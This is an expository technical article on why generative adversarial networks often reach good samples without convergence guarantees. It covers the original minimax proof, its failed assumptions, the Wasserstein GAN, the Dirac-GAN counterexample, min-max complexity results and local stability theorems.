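# Why generative adversarial networks often converge in practice without a guarantee, and what hyperparameter tuning contributes

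## The GAN game and three meanings of convergence

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other so that one learns to produce realistic data, most often images. The generator turns random noise into samples, and the discriminator gives each sample a score for whether it is real or generated. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method at the Université de Montréal in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), and for some years it produced the sharpest synthetic images. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise over many steps, have since taken the lead. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) no longer places GANs at the frontier but notes that industry still uses them because they make an image in one pass. Research on GANs also continues. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026)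 acknowledges that they have often scaled less well than diffusion models and presents a competitive transformer-based GAN.

Many GANs train to good results, although no theorem guarantees that GAN training works in practice. The 2014 paper proved convergence for an idealised version but acknowledged that the proof does not cover real networks. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2016) wrote that nobody had a theoretical argument that GAN games between deep networks should converge, or that they should not.

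The convergence often seen in practice is limited. Sample quality reaches a good level and stays there for a while, and practitioners save the weights before training goes wrong. They reach this point using objectives that differ from the one in the proof and settings chosen by trial and error.

### The two networks and the training loop

Write G(z) for the sample that the generator makes from a noise vector z, and D(x) for the probability, according to the discriminator, that x came from the real data. The original game has a single value function:

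V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real examples x and the second over noise vectors z. V is high when the discriminator scores real data near 1 and generated data near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise V and the generator's weights to lower it.

Goodfellow and colleagues alternated between the networks:

1. Draw a small batch of real examples and a batch of noise vectors, and pass the noise through the generator.
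2. Compute the gradient of V with respect to the discriminator's weights and move those weights one step uphill. Do steps 1 and 2 k times.
3. Draw fresh noise, compute the gradient with respect to the generator's weights, and move those weights one step downhill. Return to step 1.

The gradient in step 3 reaches the generator through the discriminator. The generator never receives a real image, so its only information about the data is how the discriminator's score would change if the generated pixels changed. In principle, training the discriminator to its optimum before every generator step would make its scores most informative, but this would take far too much computation, and the discriminator would overfit a finite dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, which requires the least computation. A common variant computes both gradients first and then updates both networks at once.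 Both procedures are gradient descent-ascent, in which one player steps down the gradient and the other steps up.

In practice the generator rarely trains on V itself. Its part of V, log(1 − D(G(z))), is called the minimax loss, and it provides little training signal early on. The samples are then poor and the discriminator rejects them with confidence, so D(G(z)) is close to 0, where the loss curve is almost flat. The 2014 paper already proposed a remedy, the non-saturating loss, −log D(G(z)). Suppose the discriminator computes a raw score and converts it into a probability with the logistic function. The slope of the minimax loss with respect to the raw score is then −D(G(z)), while the slope of the non-saturating loss is −(1 − D(G(z))). For a sample that the discriminator rates 1% likely to be real, the slopes are −0.01 and −0.99, so the non-saturating loss gives a signal 99 times as strong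 in the same direction. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) still presents the basic training loop with the non-saturating loss.

With the minimax loss, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. This is not true of the non-saturating loss that replaces it, and, as Goodfellow points out, no single value function describes the resulting game. A theorem about V is therefore about the minimax game, which most practitioners do not use.

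### Why a game differs from minimising a loss

An ordinary network has one loss, which depends only on its own weights and the data. A small enough step down the gradient lowers that loss, and a falling curve means progress. In a GAN, each network's loss also depends on the other network's weights, which it does not control. When the discriminator updates, the generator's loss surface changes, and the generator's last step may no longer help. Each network can therefore lower its own loss at every update while the two keep undoing each other's progress.

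For the same reason, the loss curves are a poor guide to sample quality. A flat generator loss can mean that both networks are improving in step, or that neither is improving. The loss can even fall while the samples get worse, as Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) showed in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*. They trained three standard GANs on each of two image sets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and celebrity faces (CelebA), for 200,000 generator iterations. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the generator alone for up to 10,000 more. In all six cases, the generator's objective fell rapidly from the start while its images lost all quality. A frozen discriminator is presumably reliable only on samples like those it was recently trained on, so the generator moves toward other samples that the discriminator wrongly scores highly.

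The experiment was a test for a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a solution to a game. A pair (D*, G*) is a Nash equilibrium of V if, for every other discriminator D and generator G,

V(D, G*) ≤ V(D*, G*) ≤ V(D*, G).

At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The equilibrium is local if this holds only for small changes of the weights. The trained pairs were not at even a local equilibrium, because small steps by the generator alone lowered its objective. Farnia and Ozdaglar also constructed GAN games that have no equilibrium, in which the generator is too restricted to reproduce the data.

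### Three things people call convergence

Much of the confusion about guarantees comes from using "convergence" for three different outcomes. Distribution matching, the outcome the 2014 proof concerns, means the generator's distribution becomes the data distribution. Parameter convergence means the weights of both networks settle at a fixed point, where updates no longer change them. A quality plateau means measured sample quality reaches a good level and stays there for a while. Engineers who report that a GAN "converged" usually have evidence only of a plateau.

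The parameters can converge without the generator matching the data distribution, since the weights may settle where the generator covers only part of the data. Image quality can also plateau without parameter convergence or distribution matching. In *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019) trained a GAN on MNIST until it produced good digits. From that checkpoint, joint training kept both losses and the image quality fairly steady, although the run would have diverged if continued for long enough. When they instead held the generator fixed and trained only the discriminator, the discriminator's loss dropped almost to zero, so the networks had produced good digits without having converged.

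Training can fail in several overlapping ways. In mode collapse, the generator maps many different noise vectors to the same or nearly the same output, so it loses most of the variety in the data. The 2014 paper called this "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that it can happen when the generator trains too much between discriminator updates. According to Goodfellow, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. For example, many generated images may share one colour scheme or show the same dog from different angles. In oscillation, the generator keeps moving from one kind of sample to another without settling. Both problems can occur together. On a toy dataset of several separate clusters, a GAN may produce one cluster at a time and move on whenever the discriminator learns to reject it.

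The third failure is divergence, in which the weights move away from any good solution and quality breaks down. It can begin slowly. *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (2018) lists slow outward spiralling among the reasons GANs do not converge, along with cycling around an optimum. A run can still produce a useful model before it diverges. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) trained DCGAN, an early convolutional design, on CelebA with one learning rate shared by both networks. Every such run eventually diverged, but the best first reached a respectable quality score of 21.4 after 70,000 updates.

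### How researchers measure sample quality

That score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in the same paper and which became the usual yardstick. To compute it, one passes real and generated images, typically 50,000 generated ones, through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records 2,048 internal features for each image. Let m₁ and C₁ be the mean and covariance of the features of the real images, and m₂ and C₂ those of the generated images. Then

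FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Lower is better. Mode collapse usually raises FID, because it shrinks the spread of the generated features.

FID compares only the means and covariances of image features, so it can be zero for two different distributions. A low FID is therefore evidence of a quality plateau, but it cannot show that the generator matches the data distribution. It also depends on which features Inception-v3 extracts. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) had more than 1,000 paid participants judge images from 41 generative models as real or fake. Participants found diffusion models the most realistic on three of the four datasets,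 yet GANs often had lower FIDs. GANs' reputation for quality may therefore be partly due to the metric.

FID also does not detect copying. A generator that stored its training images and replayed them would score close to zero against those images. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) treats FID as a secondary measure because reproducing images from the reference set can improve the score. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) isolates the problem with points drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution. It compares one set of "generated" points placed very close to the training points with another drawn independently from the same distribution. The two sets have almost the same Fréchet distance to the training data.

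It is less clear how much this matters for GANs. Goodfellow argued that GANs resist copying training examples because the generator has no direct access to them. But Stein and colleagues found exact copies from most of the models they tested on CIFAR-10, a small dataset of tiny images, though they found no conclusive pixel-level copies on three larger datasets. Copying therefore seems to be a concern mainly for small datasets.

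### The settings that practitioners tune

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training and training does not change. Farnia and Ozdaglar describe GANs as needing an exhaustive search over hyperparameters and architectures. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference between GAN variants such searches explain. Mario Lucic and colleagues ran a large search with a fixed tuning budget for the variants and found that none was systematically better than the others.

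The learning rate sets the length of each step, and the two networks may have different ones. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent gradients, which smooths the path but also carries old directions forward. Adam, the optimiser that most GANs use, keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the current gradient, then, leaving aside a correction for the first few steps,

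m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g

v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²

and the weight moves by the learning rate times m/√v. β1 controls the momentum: at 0.9 the average reaches back about ten steps, at 0.5 about two, and at 0 there is no momentum. β2 controls how slowly Adam adapts the step size of each weight to the typical size of its gradients. In a game, β1 carries a risk that it does not carry in ordinary training, because a gradient from ten steps ago was a response to an opponent that has since changed.

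The batch size is the number of examples used for each gradient estimate. Small batches make the gradients noisy, so the discriminator moves in a different direction at every iteration and the generator fluctuates with it. In networks with batch normalisation, which rescales features by their average over the batch, small batches can also make the batch statistics influence the generated images more than the noise vectors do. Goodfellow shows an example in which the images in one batch are all tinted orange and those in another are all tinted green.

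The update ratio is k in the training loop. A larger k keeps the discriminator closer to its optimum, which should help in theory, but Goodfellow reported no clear improvement in practice and preferred one step for each network.

Such settings can determine whether training settles at all. Schäfer and colleagues give an example with two numbers in place of two networks. One player adjusts x to lower x² + 10xy + y², and the other adjusts y to raise it. With a step size of 0.09 for x and 0.01 for y, simultaneous gradient steps spiral in to the point (0, 0). If both players use the same step size η, however small, they spiral outward, and their distance from that point grows on average by a factor of √(1 + 96η²) per step. The point (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium, even though the unequal step sizes lead the players there. When x is 0, the objective is y², so y = 0 is the worst choice for the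 player trying to raise it.

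## The 2014 convergence proof and why gradient training can escape it

Goodfellow and colleagues proved convergence for a discriminator that can be any function and a generator that can be any probability distribution, not for neural networks. Under these conditions, the game V(D, G) makes the generator's distribution converge to the data distribution. The proof is short enough to follow in full, which makes it easy to see which of its assumptions real training doesn't satisfy.

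### What the 2014 paper proved

Write p_data(x) for the density of the real data at x and p_g(x) for the density of the generated samples. For a fixed generator, the two averages in V combine into one integral:

V(D, G) = ∫ [ p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) ] dx

An arbitrary function can take any value at one x without affecting its values elsewhere, so the best discriminator maximises the bracket separately at each x. For fixed non-negative numbers a and b, the expression a log y + b log(1 − y) has slope a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero at y = a/(a + b). This gives Proposition 1 of the paper, the optimal discriminator:

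D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that the formula is a form of Bayes' rule. If a fair coin decides whether x comes from the data or from the generator, D*(x) is the probability that it came from the data. For example, if a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a generator makes flawless pictures but 90% of them are cats, the optimal discriminator gives every cat a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36 and every dog 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. The generator can therefore improve by making more dogs.

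Putting D* back into V gives the value of the game when the generator faces the best possible opponent. Call it C(G). To interpret it we need the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = ∫ p log(p/q), which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With m for the average (p_data + p_g)/2,

C(G) = −log 4 + KL(p_data‖m) + KL(p_g‖m) = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is half the sum of the two KL terms. It runs from 0, when the distributions are equal, to log 2 ≈ 0.69, when they have no samples in common. C(G) therefore lies between −log 4 ≈ −1.39 and 0. For the cats and dogs, JSD is about 0.10 and C(G) about −1.18. By Theorem 1, C(G) reaches its minimum of −log 4 only when p_g = p_data, and then D* is 1/2 everywhere.

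Theorem 1 identifies the solution but does not show that training reaches it. The paper's Proposition 2 states that p_g converges to p_data if the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator step and the step then changes p_g itself so as to lower C. For a fixed discriminator, V is linear in p_g, because p_g only supplies the weights of an average. C is the maximum of these linear functions at each p_g, so it is convex (bowl-shaped) and has no false minimum. The slope of V at the current best discriminator is also a valid slope of C, so small enough steps reach its minimum.

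### How practice departs from the assumptions

Proposition 2 assumes networks of unlimited capacity. A real generator can produce only some distributions, and the data distribution may not be among them. A real discriminator may be unable to compute D*. The generator then only has to remove the differences that discriminators of that kind can detect. Zhao notes that a smaller family of discriminators misses more discrepancies but needs fewer samples to give reliable comparisons.

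The proposition also assumes a discriminator at its optimum, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues gave theirs one update per generator update. A generator that improves against an outdated discriminator may therefore raise C. The order of play also matters, because Proposition 2 concerns a generator that minimises the value achieved by the discriminator's best reply. If the generator instead adapts fully to a fixed discriminator, its best move is to put every sample where the score is highest, which is mode collapse. Training the discriminator to its optimum each time would take a lot of computation. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) also points out that, for some GAN losses, the generator's gradient collapses when the discriminator is optimal.

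The proof also assumes that each step changes the generator's distribution directly, whereas real training changes the network's weights. Averaging two distributions gives their mixture, but averaging two sets of weights gives a third network whose samples may resemble neither original, so the bowl shape does not carry over. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that a neural generator introduces multiple critical points, where the gradient is zero. *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge* (2022) identifies a further problem. It splits each generator update into moving the current samples toward the data and then fitting the generator to the moved samples by least squares. The fit requires the output for each noise vector to land near its own target, although matching the data only requires the outputs as a group to have the right distribution. According to the paper's analysis, this stricter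 requirement alone can make a GAN diverge.

Finally, the proof uses exact averages over the two distributions, while training uses batches from a finite dataset. Zhao points out that a finite sample from a normal distribution has a JSD of log 2, the maximum, from that same distribution, because a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any finite set of points. If C were computed exactly against the training set, a perfect generator would therefore get the worst possible value.

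The original experiments did not follow the proof either. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) note in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* that the code released with the 2014 paper used the non-saturating loss for its published runs. Goodfellow and colleagues justified using neural networks by their excellent performance in practice, "despite their lack of theoretical guarantees".

### Distributions that do not overlap

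*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) reported that the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator improves, even though a nearly optimal discriminator brings training closer to the conditions of the proof. The paper attributed this to how little the distributions of real and generated data overlap.

The simplest case has a single real data point at 0 on a line and a generator that always outputs the number t. If t is not 0, the optimal discriminator outputs 1 at the data point and 0 at the generated point. The average distribution m puts half its weight on each point, so both KL terms equal log 2, and so does JSD. C(G) is therefore 0 whether t is 5 or 0.001, and it drops to −log 4 only when t is 0. Because the slope of C is zero everywhere else, gradient descent on C does not move t toward 0.

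Images are a less artificial example but may have the same problem. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 64 × 64 colour image sets 12,288 pixel values, yet its outputs can vary in at most 100 independent directions. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, for standard network layers, such outputs fill zero volume in the space of all images. They argued that real images also lie on a thin surface in this space. Two such surfaces typically miss each other or cross only in a still thinner set, as two curves on a sheet of paper cross at isolated points. The crossing has zero probability under either distribution, so a perfect discriminator exists and JSD equals log 2, no matter how close the surfaces are or how good the samples look.

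The effect of a nearly perfect discriminator on training depends on the generator's loss. For the minimax loss, Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if the discriminator's values and slopes are within ε of a perfect one, the generator's gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the samples respond to the generator's weights. The gradient therefore vanishes as the discriminator approaches perfection. They checked this on DCGAN by training it for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, freezing the generator, and training a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator learned to separate real from generated images perfectly, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even when the generator had trained for 25 passes and its samples were already very good. Meanwhile, the generator's gradient shrank quickly, in the best case by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 iterations.

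The non-saturating loss has a different weakness. When both distributions have densities and the discriminator is optimal, its gradient equals that of

KL(p_g‖p_data) − 2·JSD(p_g, p_data)

Because of its minus sign, the second term pushes the distributions apart. When the distributions nearly match, the first term is about twice as large as the second, so the net push is still toward the data. But this KL divergence heavily penalises unrealistic samples and hardly penalises missing kinds of data, which fits the common experience that GAN images look good but lack variety. Arjovsky and Bottou also showed that if the discriminator is modelled as a perfect one plus random noise, the generator's updates have infinite variance. They conceded that the noise assumption is too strong, but in the DCGAN test the non-saturating gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator trained, and applying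 them visibly damaged the samples.

If this account is right, the amount of discriminator training needs careful tuning, because too little gives the generator inaccurate gradients and too much gives it vanishing or erratic ones.

### The Wasserstein GAN

In *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou proposed avoiding the dilemma by changing what the discriminator measures. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For the two points it is |t|, which shrinks steadily as the generator approaches the data. More generally, they proved that under mild conditions, which ordinary networks meet, the distance is continuous in the generator's weights and differentiable almost everywhere, which is not guaranteed for JSD.

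Searching over all ways of moving probability is intractable, but a classical duality theorem gives an equivalent problem:

W(p_data, p_g) = max over f of { E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))] }

Here f may be any function whose slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. A network called the critic takes the place of f and outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. In the example with t > 0, the best critic is f(x) = −x. Its scores at the two points differ by t, and its slope at the generated point is −1 however far apart the points are, so the gradient always gives the generator a clear direction. Training the critic longer now makes the gradient more accurate instead of making it vanish.

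The implementation only approximates the theory. To enforce a limit on the critic's slope, known as a Lipschitz constraint, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every critic weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each update. They called this "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". The critic can take a long time to reach its optimum if the range is wide, and gradients can vanish in deep networks if it is narrow. Later versions replaced clipping with a penalty on the slope. The original version also updated the critic five times for each generator update, so the critic was only approximately optimal. On 64 × 64 images of bedrooms, the critic's loss fell as the samples improved, which makes it a more useful measure of progress than an ordinary GAN loss.

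According to Zhao, the change removes the flat objective for distributions that do not overlap, but the game is still not convex, mode collapse is still possible, and nothing guarantees that a neural critic finds the best f.

### GANs that learn where the divergence account predicts failure

Fedus and colleagues, including Goodfellow, accepted the mathematics but disputed that it describes how GANs learn. They argued that JSD characterises the equilibrium of the minimax game, and that training can approach that equilibrium along many paths, most of which do not lower JSD at every step.

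Fedus and colleagues tested a thought experiment by Arjovsky and his co-authors. The data lie on a random straight line in a high-dimensional space, and the generator produces points on a line of its own. If the two lines are parallel, JSD stays at log 2 until they coincide, so it provides no gradient to move the generator's line toward the data. Fedus and colleagues trained a GAN with the non-saturating loss and a small discriminator on tasks of this kind for 200,000 generator steps, with five discriminator updates per step, and the generator's line moved onto the data. Some of their evidence comes from single runs but, as they noted, one success is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. They also averaged results over 1,000 runs per setting and found that the fit could get worse in higher dimensions if the learning rate stayed the same. The non-saturating GAN without a gradient penalty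 was the most sensitive of the variants to its hyperparameters.

The generator can learn even when the JSD is flat, as a small example shows. If the data is at 0, the generated point is at 1, and the discriminator's raw score at position x is −10x, the discriminator gives the generated point a 0.005% probability of being real, which is nearly perfect. The slope of the minimax loss with respect to the point's position is only 0.00045, but the slope of the non-saturating loss is almost exactly 10, in the correct direction. The discriminator's score still rises toward the data, and the non-saturating loss preserves that slope even when the probability is close to 0. The theorem on vanishing gradients covers only the minimax loss.

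The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Arjovsky and Bottou described discriminators close to a perfect one, whereas Fedus and colleagues used discriminators with limited training. When Fedus and colleagues raised the number of discriminator updates per generator step from 1, 5 or 10 to 100, the non-saturating GAN did worse, as the earlier analysis suggests it would. GANs seem able to learn partly because practitioners violate the proof's assumption of an optimal discriminator. If so, the proof is a poor guide to how long to train the discriminator, and practitioners have to decide by experiment.

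### A GAN with two parameters that never settles

None of this shows whether the weights of the two networks settle down. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied an example small enough to solve by hand. In the Dirac-GAN the data are again a single point at 0. The generator has one parameter θ and always outputs θ. The discriminator has one parameter ψ and gives x the raw score ψx, which the logistic function turns into a probability. The value function from the 2014 paper becomes

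V(θ, ψ) = f(−ψθ) + f(0), where f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

Mescheder and colleagues give ψ the opposite sign, which does not change the results. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator scores real and generated data the same.

Suppose first that both players move continuously, as if the learning rate were infinitely small. The generator moves down the slope of V and the discriminator moves up:

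dθ/dt = ψ·f′(−ψθ)

dψ/dt = −θ·f′(−ψθ)

The pair's squared distance from the equilibrium is θ² + ψ², which changes at the rate 2θ(dθ/dt) + 2ψ(dψ/dt) = 2θψf′ − 2ψθf′ = 0. The distance stays constant, so the players circle the equilibrium forever.

Starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the discriminator learns a negative slope because the data lie to the left of the generated point. This pulls the generator left. When the generator reaches 0, it matches the data exactly, but ψ has by then reached −1, its steepest value, so the generator moves past the data. The discriminator then reverses its slope, which pulls the generator back to the right and past the data again. The generator matches the data perfectly twice in every cycle, so weights saved at either moment would give a perfect generator even though the run never converges.

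The Jacobian of the training dynamics, the matrix describing how both updates change near a point, leads to the same conclusion. At the equilibrium its rows are (0, f′(0)) and (−f′(0), 0), and its eigenvalues are ±f′(0)i. If their real part were negative, the parameters would move toward the equilibrium, and if it were positive, they would move away. It is zero, so the parameters circle the equilibrium. For the standard loss f′(0) = 1/2, so one trip around a small circle takes about 12.6 units of time, or 126 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

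Actual training takes steps of finite length, which move the parameters away from the equilibrium. With simultaneous updates at learning rate h, each step follows the tangent of the circle and ends slightly outside it. Near the equilibrium, the distance from it grows by a factor of √(1 + h²f′(0)²) per step. At h = 0.1 the factor is about 1.00125, which compounds to 3.5 over 1,000 steps. Mescheder and colleagues proved that the distance increases at every learning rate and from every starting point other than the equilibrium, so a smaller rate only slows the spiral. Unequal rates do not help either. If the generator uses h₁ and the discriminator h₂, the eigenvalues of the update have magnitude √(1 + h₁h₂/4), which still exceeds 1. Unequal step sizes could produce convergence in the two-number game of Schäfer and colleagues because that objective had curvature of its own, but the Dirac-GAN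 has none at its equilibrium.

In the linearised game, alternating updates exactly cancel the outward drift because the generator moves first and the discriminator's update uses the generator's new position instead of its old one. At a learning rate of h = 0.1, the quantity θ² + ψ² + 0.05θψ stays constant, so the pair moves around a nearly circular ellipse. The eigenvalues of the update have absolute value 1 for learning rates up to 4. The linear analysis does not rule out very slow convergence in the full game, but Mescheder and colleagues found stable cycles and no sign of convergence when they ran it.

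The non-saturating loss does a little better because it converges in continuous time, though extremely slowly, since the pull toward equilibrium weakens much faster than the distance to it shrinks. With simultaneous steps, this pull competes with the outward drift. By a rough calculation, the two balance at a distance of √(2h), where h is the learning rate, or about 0.45 for h = 0.1, so the players end up on a bounded cycle instead of diverging.

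The Wasserstein GAN was designed for this kind of data, but Mescheder and colleagues proved that its training generally does not converge to the equilibrium with any fixed number of critic updates per generator step and a fixed learning rate. Its critic again has the score ψx, now with ψ limited to the range from −1 to 1. The best value of ψ is −1 when θ is positive and 1 when θ is negative, so ψ would have to jump as θ crosses 0 for the critic to stay optimal. But each critic update changes ψ by only h|θ|, which is tiny when θ is near 0. Suppose h = 0.1, ψ = −1 and θ has just reached −0.01. Five critic updates bring ψ to −0.995, and the next generator step takes θ to about −0.11, farther from the data. Training would converge if the critic were trained to completion before every generator step, but practitioners rarely do this.

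Mescheder and colleagues attribute the cycling in the two-parameter Dirac-GAN to a feature that larger GANs can share. If the data lie on a thin surface, nothing in the loss flattens the discriminator's slope in directions that leave the surface, even when the generator is already perfect. That slope then pushes the generator off the data. A penalty on the slope flattens it, and data that fill the whole space can do the same. They also noted that some unregularised GANs may have stable equilibria of other kinds, though it is unclear when these exist for high-dimensional data. The Dirac-GAN is therefore a counterexample to any general convergence guarantee for plain gradient training, but it does not establish that a typical image GAN cycles.

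### General limits on min-max optimisation

A better algorithm, such as the extra-gradient method, might escape the cycles. This method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient for the real step. Without noise, it spirals inward on the bilinear game xy, in which one player picks x to lower the product and the other picks y to raise it. The Dirac-GAN has the same form near its equilibrium.

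Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, showed how fragile this success is. They proved that a wide class of methods, including simultaneous and alternating gradient steps and extra-gradient, follows the same continuous flow in the long run if the step sizes shrink suitably. Wherever the flow has an attractor, all these methods can get caught in it. The game xy is exceptional because its flow consists of perfect circles and has no such attractor, which leaves room for small differences between algorithms to decide the outcome. Hsieh and colleagues changed it slightly to

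xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

For small positive ε, the extra term pushes the players outward near the centre and inward far from it. They settle on a cycle close to the circle of radius √(4/3) ≈ 1.15, and no point on the cycle has zero gradient. Hsieh and colleagues call such a set a spurious attractor, and in their example extra-gradient converges to it, as the other methods do.

Another of their games has a stable solution near x = 0.08, y = 0.4, but an unstable cycle surrounds it and repels trajectories that approach from outside. With noisy gradients, the methods are very unlikely to find the solution. Adam failed on both games in simulations. So tuning these methods won't always make them converge. The proofs assume shrinking steps, while most GAN training uses constant ones, but constant steps behaved similarly in the simulations. Hsieh and colleagues left open whether such cycles occur in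 large GANs and did not suggest that they are the main cause of failed training.

More broadly, *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) shows that even an approximate local equilibrium can be hard to compute. At such a point, neither player can gain more than a small amount by a small move. If the moves are kept small enough, these points always exist for smooth objectives on a bounded domain. Finding one is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in a class that includes finding Nash equilibria in general games. Every problem in the class has a solution, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in all cases. The paper also proves, without relying on an unproven conjecture, that any method that only queries the objective and its gradient needs, in the worst case, a number of queries that grows exponentially with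 the dimension, the required accuracy or the steepness and curvature of the objective.

Minimisation is much easier than solving a min-max game. Gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum of a smooth, bounded function with a number of queries proportional to 1/ε, because every step until then lowers the function by at least a fixed amount, and a bounded function can fall only by a limited total. A min-max game has no quantity that must fall at every step, so a path can cycle.

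The 2020 hardness proof required constraints that tie the two players' choices together, so it did not cover GANs, where any generator weights can occur with any discriminator weights. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard even when each player chooses freely within its own range. They present this hardness as "a more fundamental reason" for the difficulty of training GANs.

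Assuming that PPAD problems have no efficient algorithm, the worst-case result shows that every efficient algorithm fails on some objectives, but not that those objectives are common. Bernasconi and Castiglioni construct their hard objectives by encoding a logical circuit and a hard equilibrium problem into the function, and there is no evidence that the loss of a GAN trained on photographs contains anything similar. The simplex method for linear programming also has a bad worst case, taking exponential time on contrived inputs, but it is fast on most practical ones.

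The hardness results also concern reaching an equilibrium, and a GAN can produce good samples without reaching one. The GANs that Farnia and Ozdaglar tested were not at even a local equilibrium, and the GAN of Schäfer and colleagues produced good digits before it diverged. Under the same assumption about PPAD, the theorems do rule out an efficient training method that is guaranteed to reach an approximate local equilibrium in every smooth two-player game. A guarantee for GANs therefore has to rely on more specific conditions, such as a start close to an equilibrium, an added penalty or a simplified network.

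## Theorems on convergence near an equilibrium

Several theorems guarantee that GAN training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium. They are compatible with the hardness results for min-max games because they do not cover how training gets that close. They also show what makes weights near an equilibrium converge to it or circle it, including several settings that practitioners tune.

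### The eigenvalue test

Close to an equilibrium the updates are almost linear, so the local behavior of training depends mainly on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of the training dynamics. In continuous-time training, the part of the displacement belonging to an eigenvalue −a + bi shrinks like e^(−at) while rotating by b radians per unit of time. If a is positive for every eigenvalue, training converges exponentially fast from any nearby start. If a is negative for some eigenvalue, training generally moves away from the equilibrium. If the smallest a is zero, as in the Dirac-GAN, the eigenvalues don't settle whether training converges, and any convergence is usually slower than exponential.

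Steps of finite length have to pass a stricter test. A simultaneous update with learning rate h multiplies the same part of the displacement by 1 + hμ, so training converges locally if |1 + hμ| is below 1 for every eigenvalue. Mescheder and colleagues write this as a limit on the learning rate:

h < 2a/(a² + b²)

Without rotation, b is zero and the limit on the learning rate is 2/a, as in ordinary minimisation. For a = 0.01, that limit is 200. With the same a and a rotation of b = 1, it drops to 0.02. A GAN can therefore pass the continuous test and still diverge at every practical learning rate.

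In neural networks, many settings of the weights compute the same function, so equilibria form continuous families. Moving along a family doesn't change what the networks compute, so the eigenvalue in that direction is zero. The theorems below apply the test only to directions that leave the family and prove convergence to the family as a whole.

### Stability when the distributions overlap

Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, applied the test to GANs in which both networks take small simultaneous steps. The 2014 proof relied on the objective being bowl-shaped for the generator. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that the objective is dome-shaped in the generator's weights even when both networks are linear and the data is one-dimensional, and minimising a dome-shaped objective is normally unstable.

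GAN training can be stable anyway because of the form of the Jacobian. At the equilibrium the discriminator gives every sample a raw score of zero. With the discriminator's weights listed first, the Jacobian consists of four blocks:

| | Discriminator's weights | Generator's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Change in discriminator's update | −Q | P |
| Change in generator's update | −Pᵀ | 0 |

The generator's own block of the Jacobian is zero because a discriminator that scores everything the same makes all generators equally good. Q measures how strongly the scores of real samples respond to the discriminator's weights, and P measures how a change in the generator changes the discriminator's gradient. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a negative real part if Q damps the discriminator in every direction and every change in the generator changes the discriminator's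 gradient. Only the discriminator is damped directly, but this also damps the generator, because a displaced generator displaces the discriminator, which loses part of that displacement while it pushes the generator back. The result also covers the non-saturating loss that practitioners use, because it has the same Jacobian at the equilibrium.

One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. The data are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the generator multiplies noise from the same range by c, and the discriminator gives x the raw score wx². The equilibrium is at c = 1 and w = 0. With f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)), as in the Dirac-GAN, f′(0) = 1/2 and f″(0) = −1/4. The Jacobian has rows (−0.1, −1/3) and (1/3, 0), and its eigenvalues are about −0.05 ± 0.33i, so training spirals inward. Simultaneous steps are stable for learning rates below 0.9. The Wasserstein loss replaces f with a straight line,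 so the entry −0.1 becomes 0 and the parameters circle the equilibrium.

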